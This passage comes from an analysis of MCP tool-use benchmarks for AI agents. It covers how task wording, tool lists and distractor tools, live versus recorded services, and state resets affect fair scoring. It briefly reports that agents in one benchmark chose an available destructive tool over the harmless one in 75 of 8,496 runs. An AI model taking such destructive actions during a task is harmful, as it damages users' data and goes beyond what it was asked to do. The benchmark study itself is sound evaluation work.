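
The instructions in *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) are much more detailed. Its 127 tasks cover five services, and the instructions average 288.6 words. In one task, the agent creates a weekend planner in Notion. The user specifies the new page's title, where to put it and which tag to search for, in numbered steps.

Li and colleagues contrast a step-by-step MCPMark instruction with their own HR request and object that such instructions spell out planning the agent should do itself. They compare 15 benchmarks and mark only Toolathlon and GAIA2, which simulates everyday tasks on a phone, as having realistic, fuzzy requests.

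Precise instructions make strict checking fair, because an agent can only be expected to meet conditions that it could have known about. MCPMark checks strictly, with scripts that average 209.8 lines of code. In one task, the agent edits an online resume in Notion. The user asks for several changes, including a new project and, below the interests section, a section with at least three skills. In the run that Wu and colleagues use as an example, the agent added only one skill and failed. That result is fair because the user asked for three. If the user had written "add my skills", a script that required three would have been arbitrary.

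Wu and colleagues try to match each request to the script that checks it. They instruct the language model that drafts tasks to avoid open-ended outcomes, and a human expert sends back any draft that a script couldn't check reliably. The expert then completes the task and alters the final state to confirm that the script accepts correct results and rejects incorrect ones. The drafting model is still supposed to write in a conversational tone, and it can make a task harder by removing unnecessary instructions.

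The two benchmarks' requests differ less in length than this suggests. The full HR request is about 230 words, not far below MCPMark's average, and more than half of it is the text of the rejection email. The requests differ in what they specify. In the HR task, the user supplies the text of the email but leaves the agent to find out who the rejected candidates are.

Precise instructions don't make a benchmark easy. GPT-5 solved 52.6% of MCPMark's precisely worded tasks in a single attempt and 30.6% of Toolathlon's vaguer ones, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored about the same on both (28.2% and 29.9%). The benchmarks also use different services and harnesses, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the wording.

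Wu and colleagues come closer to a direct test with 50 easier tasks, which they made by adding hints to the original tasks or relaxing their requirements. The model o3 solved 68.5% of these and 25.4% of the full set. But relaxing a requirement makes a task easier even if the request is no clearer, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from the hints.

### Hiding the route but not the goal

A request can also state the goal clearly but leave the agent to decide how to reach it. MCP-Atlas does this by not allowing requests to name servers or tools. This is usually fair, because the agent has a list of the tools and can work out which ones it needs.

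The ban on naming services can make a request unfair when the user's words fit more than one service. The phrase "our own online database" in the Castleman task was fair because only Notion held the advertising data. If the memory server had also held advertising records, the request would have had to name Notion to be fair. The ban also doesn't fix gaps in the goal itself, such as the three-way tie in the same task.

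In MCP-Bench, Wang and colleagues keep two versions of each task. A language model first writes a structured version with explicit instructions, then rewrites it as a conversational request without tool names or steps. If a task needs exact inputs, as in a unit conversion, the conversational version keeps all the numbers. The agent receives only the conversational version, but the language model that judges its work receives both.

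The structured version gives the judge a more definite standard than the conversational one, but grading against it is fair only if the rewriting preserves the whole goal. If the structured version specifies ten search results and the conversational version says "some", the judge might mark down an agent that returns six, although the agent couldn't have known that six was too few.

The published requests still contain a lot of detail. A user planning a week of hiking from Denver asks for a warning about any day with more than a 50% chance of rain, and for hotels within about 20 km. But a user researching melanoma asks for the five "most influential" papers of the past year on resistance to treatment. Two competent researchers could return different lists, because one might count citations and the other might follow the judgement of specialists. MCP-Bench is better suited to such requests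 than Toolathlon because its judge gives scores from 1 to 10, while Toolathlon checks for one end state. However, the scores then depend partly on how the judge interprets "influential".

Paired versions could also show how much difficulty vagueness adds. If the same agents attempted both versions of each task with the same tools and grader, any difference in their scores beyond random variation would come from the wording.

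### When the agent needs to ask

Vague requests are a bigger problem when only the user knows the missing detail. Li and colleagues tell every agent in Toolathlon to finish the task independently and not to seek confirmation, because the user will not provide any further information. The agent at least knows that it can't ask, but the designers then have to make sure that the services contain every detail that affects the grade.

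Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that in DynamicMCPBench an agent can fail for asking a sensible question. Their scorer checks for required effects and ignores the agent's final answer, so an agent that stops to ask before producing those effects gets no credit. This disadvantages models that tend to ask for clarification, probably most of all in the underspecification category, where requests are deliberately vague.

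They also found that some otherwise valid tasks refer to a file or database table that is missing when the agent is tested. A request that was clear when the explorer (the agent whose run became the task) carried it out can leave a later agent with nothing to work on. Asking the user where the file is might be the best response, but the agent would still fail.

Kamiński and colleagues propose refining the request after the explorer's run and before the distiller turns that run into a task. The refined request could also ask for details that the explorer decided for itself, such as the annual financial statements in the stock-market example.

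Another solution is to give the agent someone to ask, like the simulated customer in τ-bench. The designer then has to decide what this simulated user knows, and its answers add more variation between runs. The grader also has to distinguish useful questions from ones the agent could have answered itself. An agent wastes the user's time if it asks which room is the usual one when the calendar already shows this, even if it then books the right room.

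Wu and colleagues suggest extending MCPMark with ambiguous requests, to test whether an agent can ask clarifying questions or infer what the user means. A benchmark that offers no way to ask rewards guessing. If only the user knows how long a meeting should last, an agent that picks one hour will sometimes pass, while one that stops to ask will always fail. In real work, asking is often better, especially before an action that is hard to undo, such as sending a rejection.

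### Would two people reach the same end state?

Before any model attempts a request, its author can test whether it is fair by asking if two competent people, working separately with the same services, would reach the same end state. Both people should have the request and the agent's tools, but not the author's solution or the checking script.

In the HR task, two people should add the same ten candidates and reject the same four. They would probably write different subject lines, so the script should ignore them. In the Hugging Face task, they might disagree about whether to include the images. The author could mention the images in the request, add an earlier model page that shows what a complete upload looks like, or stop checking for them. Mentioning them makes the request less natural, adding an example takes more preparation, and dropping the check lets an agent pass with a broken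 page.

It matters that the people checking a request for ambiguity don't know the intended answer. In Li and colleagues' Toolathlon, experienced authors review every task for ambiguity, and in MCPMark the expert who helps write a task also completes it. Both steps can catch mistakes, but someone who knows what the author meant can easily overlook another reading.

Two people can also agree by luck. If 80% of competent people would read a request one way and 20% another, two of them will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and the test will miss the ambiguity. With five people, all of them will agree only about 33% of the time. Few authors have the resources to get five people to complete a task that takes dozens of tool calls. It takes much less work for each person to look through the services and write down the end state they would aim for.

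## Which tools should the agent be allowed to use?

An agent that receives only the tools used in the reference solution just has to call them correctly. If it receives a hundred tools, or has to search for them, it can fail before it reaches the right service. Designers follow four main policies, and a score under one is weak evidence of how the same agent would do under another.

### Four policies

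In MCP-Atlas, people pick the tools for each task one by one. Each task comes with 6 to 37 tools (an earlier version of the paper gave the range as 10 to 25). The average is 15.2, and the reference solution needs about four. Bandi and colleagues told the task writers to include enough tools to solve the task and to add others that look plausible but don't help.

In Toolathlon, each task has a configuration file that lists the servers the task needs, always fewer than ten, and the harness loads every tool on those servers. Li and colleagues chose this approach because mainstream agent frameworks do the same. The agent gets between 28 and 128 tools, with an average of 69.9. The distractors are the tools on those servers that the task doesn't need, so nobody selects them individually.

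In DynamicMCPBench, a program builds the agent's tool list from the tools the task needs and eight distractors. Four have the same name as another tool but belong to a different server, and the other four are near misses of other kinds.

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the agent find its own tools. The agent starts with a function for searching a catalogue of 527 tools on 70 servers and a function for running the tools it finds. Each search returns the five best matches.

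| Benchmark | What the agent sees | Source of the distractors |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 6 to 37 hand-picked tools | The task's writer |
| Toolathlon | All 28 to 128 tools of the needed servers | The needed servers themselves |
| DynamicMCPBench | The needed tools and 8 others | A program |
| LiveMCPBench | 5 tools per search, from 527 | The search results |

A harness enforces a list of allowed tools mainly by showing the model only those tools. The model can still call a tool that isn't there, by getting a name wrong or making one up. Toolathlon's harness is built on a software kit that ends the run when this happens. Li and colleagues changed it so that the agent gets an error message and can continue. Under the original rule, one wrong name would have failed an agent that could otherwise finish the task. The best models rarely make this mistake, so the change probably matters most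 for weaker ones.

The list also doesn't restrict what a tool does once it runs. An agent with a terminal and an internet connection can contact services that aren't on its list. MCP-Atlas limits this by running each server in a container that can reach only the outside services that server needs.

### Choosing the distractors

A distractor tests something only if an agent could plausibly pick it by mistake. Kamiński and colleagues built several selection methods, each aimed at a different mistake:

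- *Sibling*: another tool on the same server, such as one that retrieves a single Notion page when the task needs a database query.
- *Same name*: a tool with an identical name on another server, such as a second `search`.
- *Similar description*: a tool whose description is close to that of the needed tool, wherever it comes from. A variant accepts only tools from a different field.
- *Random*: any tool, as a baseline.

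MCP-Atlas (Bandi et al.) chooses distractor tools by judgment instead of a formula, and it describes them in two ways. It says they come from "semantically similar categories", but also that they test whether a model can ignore tools from unrelated fields. The task about Jane Castleman's paper includes both kinds. Its three spare Notion tools are closely related to the ones the agent needs, while its two domain-registration lookups have nothing to do with advertising campaigns.

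In GLM 4.5's failed run, the memory server was the distractor that mattered. It was a reasonable first guess for "our own online database", but when it returned construction records, the agent should have realized it was looking in the wrong place. The agent gave up without trying the Notion search, where a single query for "advertising" would have found the campaigns.

GLM 4.5 could not have made this mistake if the list had held only the three needed tools, because Notion would have been the only place to look for the campaigns. It is still fair to count this as a failure, since the data existed and the agent had the means to reach it. The memory server was a useful distractor because it contained something. Believable but irrelevant records test whether the agent checks what it has found, whereas an error more or less gives away that it should look elsewhere.

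The MCP-Atlas results give only a rough idea of how often distractors cause failures. Bandi and colleagues had a language model assign one main cause to each of about 6,900 failed runs by 20 models. Choosing the wrong tool was the main cause in 9.0% of them, and stopping too early in 18.7%. A run like GLM 4.5's fits both descriptions but can have only one label, so the 9.0% figure may understate the effect of distractors. The wrong-tool share is much lower for some newer models, at 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.0% for GPT-5.5. Running the same tasks without the distractors would measure their effect directly, but Bandi and colleagues leave that to future work.

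A distractor can also turn out to be a valid alternative. Kamiński and colleagues took 4,500 cases in which an agent had failed to call a required tool, and asked language models whether another tool it called had achieved the same effect. The answer was yes in 1.83% of cases for tasks built around tools with similar descriptions, and in 9.83% for tasks built around siblings. Two tools on the same server often do overlapping jobs, so an author who picks a sibling as a distractor should first try to solve the task with it and, if that works, make sure the grader accepts it.

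Some distractors test restraint. One category in DynamicMCPBench places a destructive tool next to the harmless one the task calls for, and any agent that uses the destructive tool fails. Agents used the destructive tool in 75 of the 8,496 runs where one was available (0.9%).

### What an agent can infer from the list

Every set of allowed tools hints at the solution, because whoever chose it included the tools the task needs. If an agent sees an arXiv search among its 15 tools, it can guess that the answer involves a paper, even if the user never says where to look.

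A shorter tool list that includes unneeded servers can hide the solution better than a longer one without them. Toolathlon's lists are more than four times as long as those of MCP-Atlas, but in its main results the agent gets only servers that are useful for the task. An agent asked to update candidate records could infer from an email server that it will probably have to read or send email. It could also take an unused server as a sign that it has forgotten something. That would be a mistake in the Castleman task, where the agent doesn't need Slack, the memory server or the domain lookups.

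The rule for choosing distractors can also reveal which tools a task needs. If half of the distractors share a name with a tool on another server, a name that appears twice may well belong to a tool the task needs. An agent wouldn't notice this in a single task, but a model trained on many tasks built the same way might learn it. Mixing the selection methods, or adding pairs of look-alikes in which neither tool is needed, would make the pattern less reliable.

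Designers could avoid most of these hints by giving the agent the same list of tools for every task. This is also closer to ordinary use, since people tend to connect their services once and then make many different requests. But the list has to cover all the tasks, which makes each run more expensive and means that the number of tools can itself affect the results.

The opposite fault is a list that lacks a tool the task requires. This can easily happen when a task author picks tools one by one and, for example, includes a database's query tool but not the search tool that finds the database's identifier. MCP-Atlas guards against this by having an expert carry out the reference solution in the configured environment. The check works only if the expert has exactly the tools on the agent's list, because an expert who looks up the identifier in a browser will not notice that the agent can't.

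Loading whole servers makes it less likely that a needed tool is left out, but the server itself may lack the function. Toolathlon's Hugging Face server, for example, can't update a dataset page.

### When a general tool replaces a specialised one

The Hugging Face task needs a general tool because the specialised one is not enough. More often, a general tool is an alternative to a specialised one. A web search can return facts that the task author expected the agent to get from a museum's collection server, and a few lines of Python can replace a calculator or a spreadsheet tool.

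The tools an agent is allowed to use affect how many services a task really needs. In MCP-Atlas, Bandi and colleagues count the Metropolitan Museum server as required in 66 tasks, the national parks server in 85 and a calculator in 65, but "required" here describes the reference solution. An agent might find the museum or parks information through one of the benchmark's several search servers, since much of it is on the open web. It could replace the calculator with one of at least three servers that run code, and current models can do simple sums without any tool. The number of these tasks an agent could complete without the required server therefore depends on which other tools it has.

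The grader determines whether using a different tool affects the score. MCP-Atlas grades the final answer and Toolathlon grades the state of the services, so an agent can pass either one with a different tool. Li and colleagues even note that an agent could solve their tasks without MCP, by using a graphical interface or a command line, if it had the right login details. DynamicMCPBench is stricter because most of its requirements name a tool that the agent must call, and only 15.5% of these accept more than one. An agent that finds a fact through an unlisted tool can therefore fail after doing what the user wanted, and Kamiński and colleagues haven't measured how many valid alternatives are missing.

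A designer who wants to test a particular service should put data in it that no general tool can reach, such as the private campaign records in the Castleman task, rather than ban the general tools. Most agents in real use have a web search or a way to run code, and a user with a question about a national park doesn't mind where the answer comes from. A code runner weakens the safeguard only if the agent can use it to find the credentials for the private service, so the designer should keep those out of any files the agent can read.

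### What extra tools cost

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of unrelated tools directly. The main results of MCP-Universe come from runs in which the agent had only the servers relevant to each task. They then connected seven servers with 94 tools for every task, and success fell:

| Model and type of task | Relevant servers only | Seven servers | Difference in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, location and navigation | 22.22% | 11.11% | 5 of 45 |
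| GPT-4.1, browser automation | 23.08% | 15.38% | 3 of 39 |
| GPT-4.1, financial analysis | 40.00% | 35.00% | 2 of 40 |

The last column follows from the published percentages, which fit only these numbers of tasks if the six types add up to the benchmark's 231. Where the success rate halved, the difference was five tasks. Agents' results vary from run to run, so differences of two or three tasks could be chance. Luo and colleagues also chose these three as examples of a decline. Together, the examples make it likely that unrelated tools do some harm, but they don't show how much.

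Li and colleagues expect the same in Toolathlon because the agent has to pick out the relevant tools and ignore the rest. Their main results come from runs that exclude unrelated servers.

Kamiński and colleagues found no such effect when they changed which distractors an agent saw. They had predicted that distractors with similar descriptions would make agents call the right tool on the wrong server at least 15 percentage points more often than random ones. The difference was 0.6 points for both models they tested. Accuracy also varied little across six ways of choosing distractors, with glm-5.1 solving between 56% and 61% of 350 tasks and deepseek-v4-pro between 55% and 59%. In another test, with five models, accuracy stayed level as they raised the share of same-name look-alikes among the distractors in steps to 100%.

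Distractors may still be harmful, because two features of the benchmark make them easier to recognize. It puts the server's name in front of every tool's name, so two tools called `search` don't look identical to the agent. It also answers calls from a recording of the original successful run and returns an error for any call the recording doesn't cover, so an agent that tries a distractor will usually learn at once that it chose the wrong tool. GLM 4.5 had no such help, because the memory server returned real records. The experiments show that current agents can tell labelled look-alikes apart in a short list, but not what happens when the wrong tool returns a believable answer.

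Kamiński and colleagues also tested how the length of the tool list affects performance, but with only one model, minimax-m3. The model solved 44.0% of 150 tasks in a single attempt with its usual short list, and 36.0% with all 1,168 of the benchmark's tools. Both lists included the needed tools, so the eight-point loss comes from the extra ones. The size of the loss is uncertain because each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, but its direction agrees with the results from MCP-Universe. Kamiński and colleagues didn't repeat the test with more models because the long list made each request 10 to 30 times as large as in the other conditions.

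### Searching a catalogue

When the full list of tools is too long to show the agent, a search step has to select from it. Kamiński and colleagues tested this on the same 150 tasks. A program used an embedding model to compare the user's request with the description of every tool, and gave the agent the tools whose descriptions were closest in meaning. The table shows the share of tasks solved in one attempt.

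| Tools shown | Tasks with every needed tool in view | Claude Haiku | Kimi | MiniMax | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed tools and distractors | 100% | 37.3% | 42.7% | 44.0% | 54.0% |
| Best 4 of 1,168 | 36.7% | 16.7% | 21.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Best 8 | 48.0% | 21.3% | 24.7% | 24.0% | 30.7% |
| Best 16 | 62.7% | 24.0% | 33.3% | 31.3% | 38.0% |
| Best 32 | 75.3% | 28.7% | 34.7% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
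| All 1,168 | 100% | not run | not run | 36.0% | not run |

With eight tools, the four models lose between 16 and 23 points, mostly because the search found every needed tool for only 48% of the tasks (second column). Across all the search conditions, agents succeeded in only one of 1,905 attempts at tasks for which a needed tool was missing.

That last result is nearly true by definition, so it is not strong evidence that a missing tool makes a task impossible. The scorer requires a call to one of the accepted tools for each requirement, and a task counts as out of reach when the agent can see none of the accepted tools for some requirement. An agent that got the same information another way would still fail. The loss might be smaller in a benchmark that grades only the answer.

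The search also hid differences between the models. With eight tools, no model could be expected to solve more than about 48% of the tasks, and this limit lowers a strong model's score more than a weak one's. Qwen lost 23.3 points and Claude Haiku lost 16.0. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 16.7 points to 9.3 with eight tools and 6.0 with four. Comparing models this way would largely measure the search program, which they all shared. Kamiński and colleagues therefore keep search out of their main results and argue that a pass rate means little unless the designer also reports which tools the agent could see.

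Their search was also harder than it needed to be, because the program ran only once, before the agent started, with only the user's request as input. A request usually describes the goal but not the steps in between. For example, a request for a meeting hosted by a colleague doesn't resemble the description of a tool that turns phone numbers into user IDs, so the search may well miss that tool. An agent that can search for itself could try to create the meeting, learn that it needs an ID, and then look for a way to get one.

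LiveMCPBench gives the agent this chance. The agent describes the tool it wants, receives five candidates, and can search again at any point. The program compares the agent's description with the descriptions of both the server and the tool, and combines the two similarities:

score = (server similarity × tool similarity) × the larger of the two

Suppose one candidate has similarities of 0.9 and 0.4, and another has 0.6 for both. The product is 0.36 in each case, but the first candidate scores 0.324 and the second 0.216. The formula favours a strong match on one level over moderate matches on both. This helps when a server clearly fits the request but the description of its tool is vague.

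Claude Sonnet 4 searched about three times per task and solved 75 of the 95 tasks, or 79%. When each search returned only one tool, it solved 61. Returning ten tools instead of five didn't change the total. Mo and colleagues infer that the search engine, not the number of results, is the main limit. Most of the 12 models they tested solved between 30% and 50% of the tasks, and many of these searched less than twice per task and used little more than one tool. But more searching doesn't always help, since Claude Opus 4 searched more often than Sonnet 4 and solved fewer tasks.

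Annotators then sorted the two Claude models' failures by cause. In nearly half, the agent's query was reasonable but the search engine didn't return a suitable tool. One query was for a tool to convert a YouTube video to MP3. The catalogue had a downloader that could do this, but the search missed it because its description referred to extracting audio tracks. In other failures, the query was the problem. For instance, the agent searched for one tool to summarise the news and save the summary as a PDF, although the catalogue had a separate tool for each step. The success rates imply only about 48 failed runs across the two models, so the exact shares are uncertain.

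A large catalogue also changes which services a benchmark can include. To build LiveMCPBench, Mo and colleagues started with 5,588 server configurations from an online marketplace and removed all those that needed an access key, so that anyone could run the benchmark without registering for dozens of services. This probably excludes most services that hold a user's private records. LiveMCPBench can therefore test whether an agent finds a suitable public tool among hundreds, but is less suited to testing whether the agent knows which of the user's accounts to look in.

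### Should designers repair the tool descriptions?

An agent knows a tool mainly through its description. Kamiński and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hasan and colleagues, who found that 97% of the MCP tool descriptions they examined had at least one "smell", a sign of poor quality that may or may not cause an error. A designer who takes servers from the internet should therefore expect flawed descriptions, though the flaws won't necessarily mislead agents.

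Flaws in tool descriptions do more damage when the agent has to search for tools. An agent given a short list can often guess what a badly described tool does from its name and arguments, but an agent searching a catalogue never sees a tool whose description doesn't match the query. The audio tool in LiveMCPBench had an accurate description, but the search might have found it if the description had also mentioned MP3.

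Benchmark designers differ in how much they repair the tools they use. Kamiński and colleagues show agents the developers' original tool descriptions, because they want to measure the agent rather than the person or program that rewrites the text. Li and colleagues improved the outputs, error handling and range of tools on many of Toolathlon's servers. Mo and colleagues left the servers unchanged but had a language model write a new summary of each one for the search engine to use.

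Repairing a faulty tool description makes an agent's failures easier to interpret. If a description says that a tool accepts a date when it needs a timestamp, an agent that follows it will get an error through no fault of its own. But agents in ordinary use encounter faulty descriptions too, and part of their skill is reading the error and correcting the call. A benchmark with perfect descriptions would therefore overstate how well an agent copes with the servers people install. Li and colleagues plan to publish their improved servers so that other people can install them, which partly avoids this problem.

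Designers have the strongest reason to repair a tool description when it is false or omits something the agent can't discover by trying the tool. They have less reason when the description is only vague or clumsy, because an agent can often learn what the tool does by calling it. A designer who isn't sure can run the same tasks with the original and repaired descriptions. If a task becomes solvable only after the repair, its earlier failures were due more to the server's descriptions than to the agents.

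## Should tasks run on live services, local copies or recordings?

A benchmark designer can connect each of the agent's tools to the live service on the internet, the real software running in a container on the tester's machine, a simulated application written for the benchmark, or a recording of earlier responses. The best choice depends mainly on whether the task changes data and whether its correct answer changes over time. A single task can use different options for different services.

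| What answers the call | Same data for every run? | Which routes work? | Can the agent change data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | No | All of them | Yes, but real accounts and people may be affected |
| Real software in a container | Yes, if a script resets it | All that the software allows | Yes |
| Simulated application | Yes, if a script resets it | Those that its author programmed | Yes |
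| Recorded responses | Yes | Those that the recording covers | No, it only receives the recorded reply |

### How much live services change

A live service takes no work to build and behaves as it does for ordinary users, including its rate limits and error messages. But it also changes without notice, so the same call can return different results over time (*drift*).

Kamiński and colleagues measured drift on the servers behind DynamicMCPBench, where 88% of the tasks read live data and the other 12% change data on a server. They took 246 recorded reference runs, up to three for each of 100 servers, and left out servers that can write data. A program then sent the recorded calls to the live servers without involving a model, so an agent's choices couldn't explain any difference in the results.

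The program counted a call as identical if the live result matched the recording, and as drifted if the call succeeded but returned something else. A call was broken if it failed because the tool's interface had changed or the data it needed had disappeared. The program could classify 938 calls to 113 servers, including some outside the original 100 that were used in some runs. Of these calls, 33% were identical, 67% had drifted and 0.4% were broken.

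| Domain | Identical | Drifted | Broken | Calls | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 90% | 10% | 0% | 29 | 10 |
| Finance and markets | 58% | 42% | 0% | 74 | 16 |
| AI and agent tools | 36% | 64% | 0% | 115 | 9 |
| Industry and business | 29% | 71% | 0% | 41 | 5 |
| Reference and knowledge | 27% | 73% | 0% | 48 | 6 |
| Geography and weather | 27% | 60% | 13% | 30 | 6 |
| Law and compliance | 26% | 74% | 0% | 432 | 27 |
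| Government statistics | 25% | 75% | 0% | 61 | 4 |
| Science and health | 19% | 81% | 0% | 47 | 3 |
| Other domains | 43% | 57% | 0% | 61 | 27 |
| All | 33% | 67% | 0.4% | 938 | 113 |

Developer tools were the most stable, which Kamiński and colleagues attribute to content that is versioned and rarely rewritten. Scholarly and government sources, which rank their search results, were among the least stable. The percentages work out to only four broken calls, all in geography and weather.

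Law and compliance supplied 46% of the calls, many of them to one publisher's servers for different countries. Some of these servers reproduced every result and others almost none. Without this domain, the overall share of identical results would still be low, at about 38%. Several other domains have too few calls for a precise estimate.

Another 320 calls failed for reasons the program couldn't identify, and the percentages exclude them. If all those failures were permanent, the broken share would be 26%. The program retried a call only once, which isn't enough to tell a dead service from a busy one.

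Testers can cause such failures themselves. In an earlier, narrower measurement, nine of ten Wikipedia runs failed because the team's own simultaneous requests exceeded the site's rate limit. In the larger measurement, the team never sent two requests to the same server at once. A benchmark that runs many agents in parallel on live services can exceed rate limits in the same way and record the errors as the agents' failures.

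A drifted result doesn't always make the recorded answer wrong. If a search returns the same paper in third place instead of first, the paper's abstract is still the same, but if a call returns a new share price, the recorded answer is wrong. So at most 67% of these calls had a recorded answer that was out of date.

Drift in live data makes scores hard to compare even when no task breaks. Two models tested a month apart get different data, and the difference is larger for government statistics than for developer tools. A model could gain or lose points because of when it was tested and which topics its tasks covered.

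### Asking questions whose answers stay the same

MCP-Atlas runs on live services, and Bandi and colleagues try to make drift harmless by using only read-only tasks. The agent can search and retrieve, but no task requires it to create a record, send a message or modify a file. This is meant to keep the live services intact, and because a successful run changes nothing, the next run can start from the same data. For example, none of the 15 tools in the task about Jane Castleman's paper can write to Notion or Slack.

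The benchmark's makers also seeded some private data, such as the advertising campaigns in the Castleman task. The winning engagement rate changes only if someone edits the campaign database, whereas arXiv search results can change when anyone posts a new paper.

Bandi and colleagues also pin the version of each server's software, which keeps the tools' names and arguments the same but doesn't stop the services behind them from changing. If arXiv changes how it ranks papers, the pinned server returns results in the new order. If a service retires the interface that the pinned version uses, the tool stops working until someone updates it.

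The most important protection is to require that the correct answer not change over time. The Castleman and AssaultCube tasks both ask about the past, so their answers stay the same even if search results change.

Even data about the past can change. If a domain lapses and someone else registers it, its registration date changes. When a company splits its shares, data providers often adjust its old share prices to match. Bandi and colleagues list such adjusted prices among the difficulties of financial servers and acknowledge that scores may vary if the services change. Rerunning the reference trajectories from time to time would reveal many of these changes before they cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

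The rule excludes many of the questions people most need a live tool to answer, such as what the weather will be tomorrow or which emails still need a reply. It also makes memorization easier, because a public fact that stays true can enter the training data of later models. The read-only limit excludes most office work that ends in an action, such as booking a room or entering a grade. Bandi and colleagues plan to add such tasks in controlled synthetic environments.

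A designer who wants current questions can instead let the answers change and look them up again for each run. In Toolathlon, Li and colleagues include some tasks that depend on NVIDIA's latest shareholder information or on current train schedules. For these tasks, the checking script looks up the answer itself and compares it with the agent's.

This allows questions about the present, but the timetable might change between the agent's lookup and the script's. The agent would then fail even though its answer was correct when given. The script's lookup can also fail, so the harness needs to report that separately instead of counting it against the agent.

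### Replaying a recorded run

*Replay*, which predates MCP, means serving recorded tool responses instead of live ones. ToolBench depended on thousands of online APIs, and its results became hard to reproduce as the APIs changed or disappeared. StableToolBench (2024) addressed this with a virtual server that stores API responses and returns them when an agent makes the same call again. If no response is stored, a language model imitates the API, which lets the agent continue but may give it invented information.

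Kamiński and colleagues point out that such a store preserves individual calls but not whole sequences of calls. In a hypothetical case, a search result stored in March might list a document that was gone by June, when someone first stored a call to open it. Each response was accurate when it was stored, but the service was never in a state that would return both.

DynamicMCPBench derives each task from a successful run and tests agents against a recording of that run. When an agent calls a tool, the harness compares the arguments with those of the recorded calls, field by field, and falls back on text similarity where needed. If the match scores at least 0.75, the agent receives the recorded result. Otherwise it receives an error. This step doesn't use a model, so the same call always gets the same response, and models tested months apart get the same data.

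The agent can still reorder calls that don't depend on each other, and it can make extra calls. But it can't successfully take a route that the reference run never took, because the harness has no response to return.

Replay can fail a valid approach, as in the task comparing Apple, Microsoft and Google. The reference run retrieved a year of share prices with a tool called `download`, but the task's requirements also accept `get_price_history`, which does the same job. Replay can return results only for tools that the reference run used, and the printed run contains only `download`. An agent that chooses `get_price_history` would therefore get an error, although the same call could work on the live server.

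The agent can recover by trying `download` next, since extra calls carry no penalty. But an agent that reasonably concludes the price data is unavailable will fail. So replay favours agents that try several tools after an error, as well as agents that happen to choose the recorded route.

No matching threshold avoids every mistake. A strict threshold rejects calls that request the same information slightly differently, such as one company at a time instead of all three together, while a loose one can let an agent receive the right data after asking for the wrong thing. The text-comparison library that DynamicMCPBench uses rates the dates 2024-05-01 and 2024-06-01 as 90% similar. If the harness relied on that rating for a date field, an agent that asked for the wrong month could receive the recorded data for the right one. Checking the task's requirements would reveal the mistake only if they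 also specified the date.

Replay works poorly for tasks that change data, because it stores replies rather than the data. For example, the reference run might create a page called "Autumn plan" and then search for it. Another agent might call its page "Plan for autumn", which the user would accept just as readily, but its search will either return an error or find a page with a title the agent never wrote. A designer could record more runs to cover more titles, but a working copy of the application would handle any title.

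Kamiński and colleagues accept these drawbacks so that they can compare models fairly. Their software also has a live mode in which any route can work, but they don't use it for the leaderboard because results would depend on the test date. They treat their published scores as lower bounds, since the scorer can mark a valid run as failed if it took another route.

Recordings also go out of date. If a user asks for the latest quarterly earnings, the recorded figures will soon be several quarters old, and a newer model may detect this and keep searching for more recent ones. The harness can avoid this by giving the agent the recording date. DynamicMCPBench also has a refresh step that repeats the reference runs on the live servers and flags tasks whose effects no longer occur, so that maintainers can replace them.

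### Running the real software locally

Li and colleagues use remote services for much of Toolathlon, including Google Sheets, Google Calendar, Notion and the database service Snowflake. They run four applications in local containers:

- Poste.io, a mail server, which takes the place of Gmail.
- Canvas, the course-management system.
- WooCommerce, which runs online shops and takes the place of Shopify.
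- Kubernetes, which manages software across a cluster of computers.

The benchmark uses containers because some realistic data is very hard to create on a remote service. To fill a Gmail inbox with messages from hundreds of people, every team using the benchmark would need hundreds of Google accounts and would have to restore the inbox before each run. A Canvas course with dozens of students would need a real account for each student. On a local copy, a script can create all the accounts, add the messages or coursework, and later remove everything.

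An agent using a local open-source substitute still works with real software, so it can take any route the software allows, and the application's data changes only when someone changes it. The main drawback is that the substitute differs from the original product. Gmail, for example, organises messages with labels and has its own search syntax, and an agent on a plain mail server doesn't have to handle either. Such differences matter less for an agent that calls tools than for one that clicks through web pages, because two mail servers can offer nearly identical tools for reading and sending. Many products have no open-source equivalent, so the designer has to use the remote service or build a simulation.

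Containers also make it practical to run tasks in parallel. Li and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 108 tasks in about 70 minutes, ten at a time, on a machine with 16 processors and 64 GB of memory. Each task had its own container, so no agent could alter another's files.

This separation covers only what is inside the container. If two agents edited the same remote Notion page at the same time, each could spoil the other's result. A designer can give every run its own copy of the page or let only one run use it at a time.

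Local data can go out of date too. If a user asks about "last week's orders" and the shop's orders all date from March, the request makes sense only in March or early April. To fix this, the setup script can calculate the order dates from the day of the run, or the task writer can name a specific week in the request.

### Filling and resetting the initial state

The same request can be easy or hard depending on the data the agent finds. Li and colleagues compare a folder that contains one useful file with a folder of ten files, some useful and some irrelevant. In the first folder the agent can simply open the file, but in the second it has to work out which files matter.

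The initial state also determines which parts of a request the task tests. In Toolathlon's homework task, the agent should grade only each student's latest submission. If no student had submitted twice, an agent that ignored this instruction would get every grade right. In the HR task, the agent has to reject applicants for positions that aren't open. If every position were open, an agent that never checked would pass.

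A designer can therefore make sure that, for each condition in the request, the data contains at least one case where it applies and one where it doesn't. In the HR task, four of the ten applicants wanted positions with no vacancies, so an agent that rejects everyone or no one fails.

Li and colleagues argue that most earlier benchmarks began with empty or oversimplified data. Toolathlon's setup scripts first clear an application's data and then refill it. Clearing at the start is safer than at the end, because a run that crashes may never reach its final step.

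Without a reset between runs, the checking script for the HR task could fail an agent that follows the request and pass one that does nothing. After one successful run, the sample entries are gone, the ten candidates are in the database and the four rejections have been sent. A second agent that follows the request would add the candidates again and might fail because of the duplicates. A second agent that did nothing would leave the database as the script expects, and could pass without making any tool calls if the mail server still held the first agent's rejections.

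People could not set up the initial states by hand for a full comparison. Li and colleagues tested 17 model configurations three times on every task, which comes to 3,672 setups for the 72 tasks with an initial state.

Remote services are harder to restore than local ones. A script can rebuild a Notion database with the same contents, but Notion will give it a new identifier. Any part of the task that contains the old identifier will then fail, including a stored reference trajectory like the one in the Castleman task. The setup script can pass the new identifier to the checking script, or the checking script can find the database by its title.

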